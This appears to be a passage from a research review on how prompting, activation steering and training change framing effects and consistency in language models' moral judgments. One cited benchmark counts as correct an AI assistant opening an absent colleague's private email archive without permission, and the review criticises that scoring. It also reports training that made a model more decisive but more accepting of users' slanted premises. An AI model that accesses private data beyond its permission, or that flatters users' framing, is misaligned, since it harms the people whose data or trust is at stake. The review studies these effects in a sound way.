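Larger reasoning budgets reduced the yes-no bias of several Claude models but not the effect of irrelevant numbers on Claude Haiku 4.5. MINT Research found that turning reasoning on generally made models' rankings more monotonic. There is no obvious way for the errors in that test to come from failing to match an answer word to a written decision, so reasoning may sometimes improve the comparison itself. When the answer word is the only problem, letting the model state its decision in one sentence before it answers should be enough.

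When a judgment shifts because of what the wording suggests, more reasoning about the same words may not help. The model could instead ask for the fact it is guessing at. For instance, before judging the man who questioned his girlfriend's tea, it could ask whether she had wanted him to watch her caffeine. Her wishes matter much more than the tone of his last sentence. Such a question is worthwhile only if the answer could change the verdict, and a model that asked about everything would be avoiding a judgment. Extra facts also don't guarantee consistency. In Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, GPT-4o-mini was about as sensitive to gain and loss wording after opening four information cards as after opening none.

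### Telling a model which strategy to use

Resource-rational contractualism suggests another kind of correction, in which a model should switch, when appropriate, from following a rule to working out what people would agree to. Levine and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour with prompts alone, in a proposal released in 2025 and presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

The researchers developed the prompts on 130 of the stories about Hank, then tested them on the 240 stories about AI agents, half easy and half hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the agent stories by turning hard stories into easy ones and vice versa, and by producing three versions of each with slightly different harms and benefits. The 240 stories therefore cover far fewer separate situations. In every story the agent could break a rule, and the model being tested had to end its answer with yes or no.

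The table compares the three instructions described earlier with a prompt that gave no guidance on how to reason.

| Prompt | Tokens used | Accuracy on easy stories | Accuracy on hard stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Very few | Nearly perfect | Noticeably lower |
| Find the obvious rule and apply it | Few | Nearly perfect | Low |
| Simulate a negotiation | Most | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
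| Choose between the rule and the negotiation | In between | Nearly perfect | High |

The prompt that let models choose a strategy helped most with o4-mini, the smallest of the four models.

In one hard story, an AI assistant can rescue a project by retrieving a single work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who is away and unreachable. Success would bring the team $1.2 million in bonuses and secure Chloe's job for two years. DeepSeek R1 answered no when given no guidance and when told to apply rules. It answered yes under the other two prompts, reasoning that Chloe would consent because she had so much to gain.

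Levine and colleagues count yes as the correct answer because it benefits everyone involved, the contractualist standard they applied to every story. The negotiation prompt tells the model to treat whatever the bargainers decide as the moral answer and to ignore prior assumptions about rights and virtue. The nearly perfect score with this prompt therefore shows that models can apply a contractualist standard when told to, but not that they judge better by other standards. A company that never wants its agents to open private files without permission would count yes as wrong.

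The results may also reflect a preference for one answer word. "Yes" is correct in every hard story and "no" in every easy one, so a model that leaned towards "no" would do very well on the easy stories and worse on the hard ones, as the models did without guidance. Writing out a negotiation might have helped partly because it gave the model a stated decision that its answer could match. The researchers could check this by also asking "Should you leave the email alone?", which reverses the correct answers.

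Levine and colleagues did not test any rewordings, so the experiment does not show whether the prompts make judgments more consistent. Wording could even affect the choice of strategy, which depends on how unusual the case seems to the model. A story that mentions "a one-time access" may sound more routine than one that mentions "a breach of privacy". Levine and colleagues say researchers still need to verify whether the extra computation caused the higher accuracy.

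The approach has an advantage over penalising contradictions because it gives the model a reason for treating some cases differently. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that all the neighbours have agreed to. A model that treats the ban as a substitute for the neighbours' agreement can allow the party and explain why it would enforce the ban on another night. Stenseke and colleagues want to permit this sort of open, justified exception. As alternatives to prompting, the proposal suggests training models on examples of this reasoning or using reinforcement learning that rewards both accuracy and efficiency.

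### Editing the model's internal activity

Hwang and colleagues try to remove framing effects from inside the model. Their benchmark contains 24,070 scenarios covering moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. As before, the measure is how often a choice flips when a scenario is rewritten to emphasise particular values, a time horizon or vivid details.

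Their method, VALIGN, begins with an instruction to step back from how the case is presented and rely on core values. The researchers also ask the model what values it bases its decisions on and record its internal activity at one layer as a direction *w*. They then compare the activity produced by original and rewritten scenarios to find the four directions *v*₁ to *v*₄ that respond most to changes in time horizon and vividness. When the model judges a new case, the method changes its activity *h* in two steps:

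*h*\* = *h* + α*w*

*h*′ = *h*\* − Σ (*h*\* · *v*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ.

The first step pushes the activity towards the model's stated values by an amount α. The second removes the part of the activity that lies along the four framing directions. In a two-dimensional example, if the activity is 3 units along a framing direction and 4 units along the other dimension, the second step leaves 0 and 4.

The table shows the percentage of choices that flipped across all three types of rewriting.

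| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to evaluate objectively | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Instruction to rely on values, in the system message | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

VALIGN led to the fewest flips in all three models. But in Qwen, an instruction about values in the system message led to nearly as few, without changes to the model's internal activity. The instruction's position mattered a good deal, since it did not help Llama or Mistral when it came directly before or after the question.

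Telling the models to be objective appears to have backfired, as does asking them for a rationale before the decision. However, a flip rate near 50% is about what one would expect from two unrelated answers to a two-option question. These prompts may have changed the models' verdicts in general rather than making them more sensitive to framing.

Removing parts of VALIGN shows which ones matter. In Llama, changes in time horizon flipped 30.2% of choices without correction and 13.3% with the full method. Removing the step that takes out the framing directions raised the figure to 45.6%, while removing the push towards the model's stated values lowered it slightly, to 12.5%. But when the rewriting emphasised particular values, removing that push raised the rate from 12.8% to 28.7%. So the idea that stable values protect a model from framing has support for one kind of rewriting but not for the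 others.

Fewer flips did not always mean better decisions. On the rewritten triage cases, VALIGN raised every model's accuracy, but only to between 45.8% and 54.2%, roughly what guessing between two options would give. On the role conflicts, Qwen's accuracy rose by as much as 16.5 points, while Llama's fell under all three types of rewriting. Mistral's fell by 18.8 points, to 42.1%, when the rewriting emphasised values. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pushing a model towards its stated values may conflict with the social obligations that decide these cases.

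Some of the flips may not have been errors. In one scenario, rewording changed an option to fund a community's immediate needs for food, shelter and healthcare into an option to fund its "enduring needs" over the long term. The quality check gave this rewording the highest possible score, but it matters a great deal to a hungry person whether food arrives this week or next year. A method that makes a model ignore that difference removes a relevant fact along with the framing.

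The results also come mostly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, VALIGN reduced flips from 86.1% to 38.2%. That remaining rate is still higher than the uncorrected rate of any of the three smaller models. Users of commercial models cannot apply the method themselves, because it requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Why consistent verdicts can be no better

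*Consistency Is Not Validity* shows most clearly that a correction can succeed by one measure and fail by another. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to improve the moral judgment of Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories, writing eight answers each time. It then judged its own answers in pairs, and reinforcement learning favoured the winners. The model compared each pair in both orders, and a preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie.

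After training, the model was more decisive. On 680 ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. On 1,391 requests for everyday advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model's judgment did not improve on any measure meant to test it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5% of replies, up from 5.2%. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3%). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

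A short calculation shows how little consistency guarantees. Suppose one of two options is right, and let *d* be the share of cases in which reversing the order changes the verdict. Each of those cases produces one right and one wrong answer. If *a* is the model's accuracy in the remaining cases, its overall accuracy is

(1 − *d*) × *a* + *d*/2.

If a model is right in 60% of the cases where it gives the same answer after the options are swapped, cutting its rate of self-contradiction from 14.3% to 6.6% raises overall accuracy from 58.6% to only 59.3%. If training also lowers accuracy on the consistent cases to 57%, overall accuracy falls to 56.5%, even though the model contradicts itself less than half as often. A model that always chose to do nothing would never contradict itself when the options were swapped, but it would be wrong whenever someone ought to act.

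The calculation doesn't explain why the model accepted the user's framing more often. *Consistency Is Not Validity* proposes that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the premise already in the prompt is the easiest one to build on. Suppose a user asks how to make a selfish friend apologise, but the story suggests the friend did nothing wrong. A decisive model may accept that the friend is selfish and give firm advice. Reversing the order of two possible replies doesn't change that premise, so the advice stays the same and the model passes the consistency test.

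An experiment without training fits this explanation. With four examples of direct, well-chosen answers in its prompt, the original model changed only 2.1% of its verdicts when the options were reversed. It also sided with the narrator much less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies, far more than after any training run.

Training also improved consistency only in the role it rewarded. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, reversing the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Developers who test a model only as an adviser could therefore miss that it has become a less consistent judge.

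The evidence comes from one small model and a single run of each version of the training. The model itself scored how often its replies accepted the user's framing. Scores from a larger model in the same family also rose, by 4.3 points, but the two models' scores often differed on individual replies, and nobody checked either set against human ratings. The explanation about convenient premises is untested, since the researchers did not track whether acceptance of the user's framing rose together with decisiveness during training.

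The practical danger is that the corrected model looks more trustworthy. Dentella and colleagues warn that people tend to believe confident answers from AI and may mistake a model without biases for a neutral one. A developer who checked only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have concluded that the training worked. To catch the failure, the developer would also need to test whether the model challenges false or slanted premises in a user's account.
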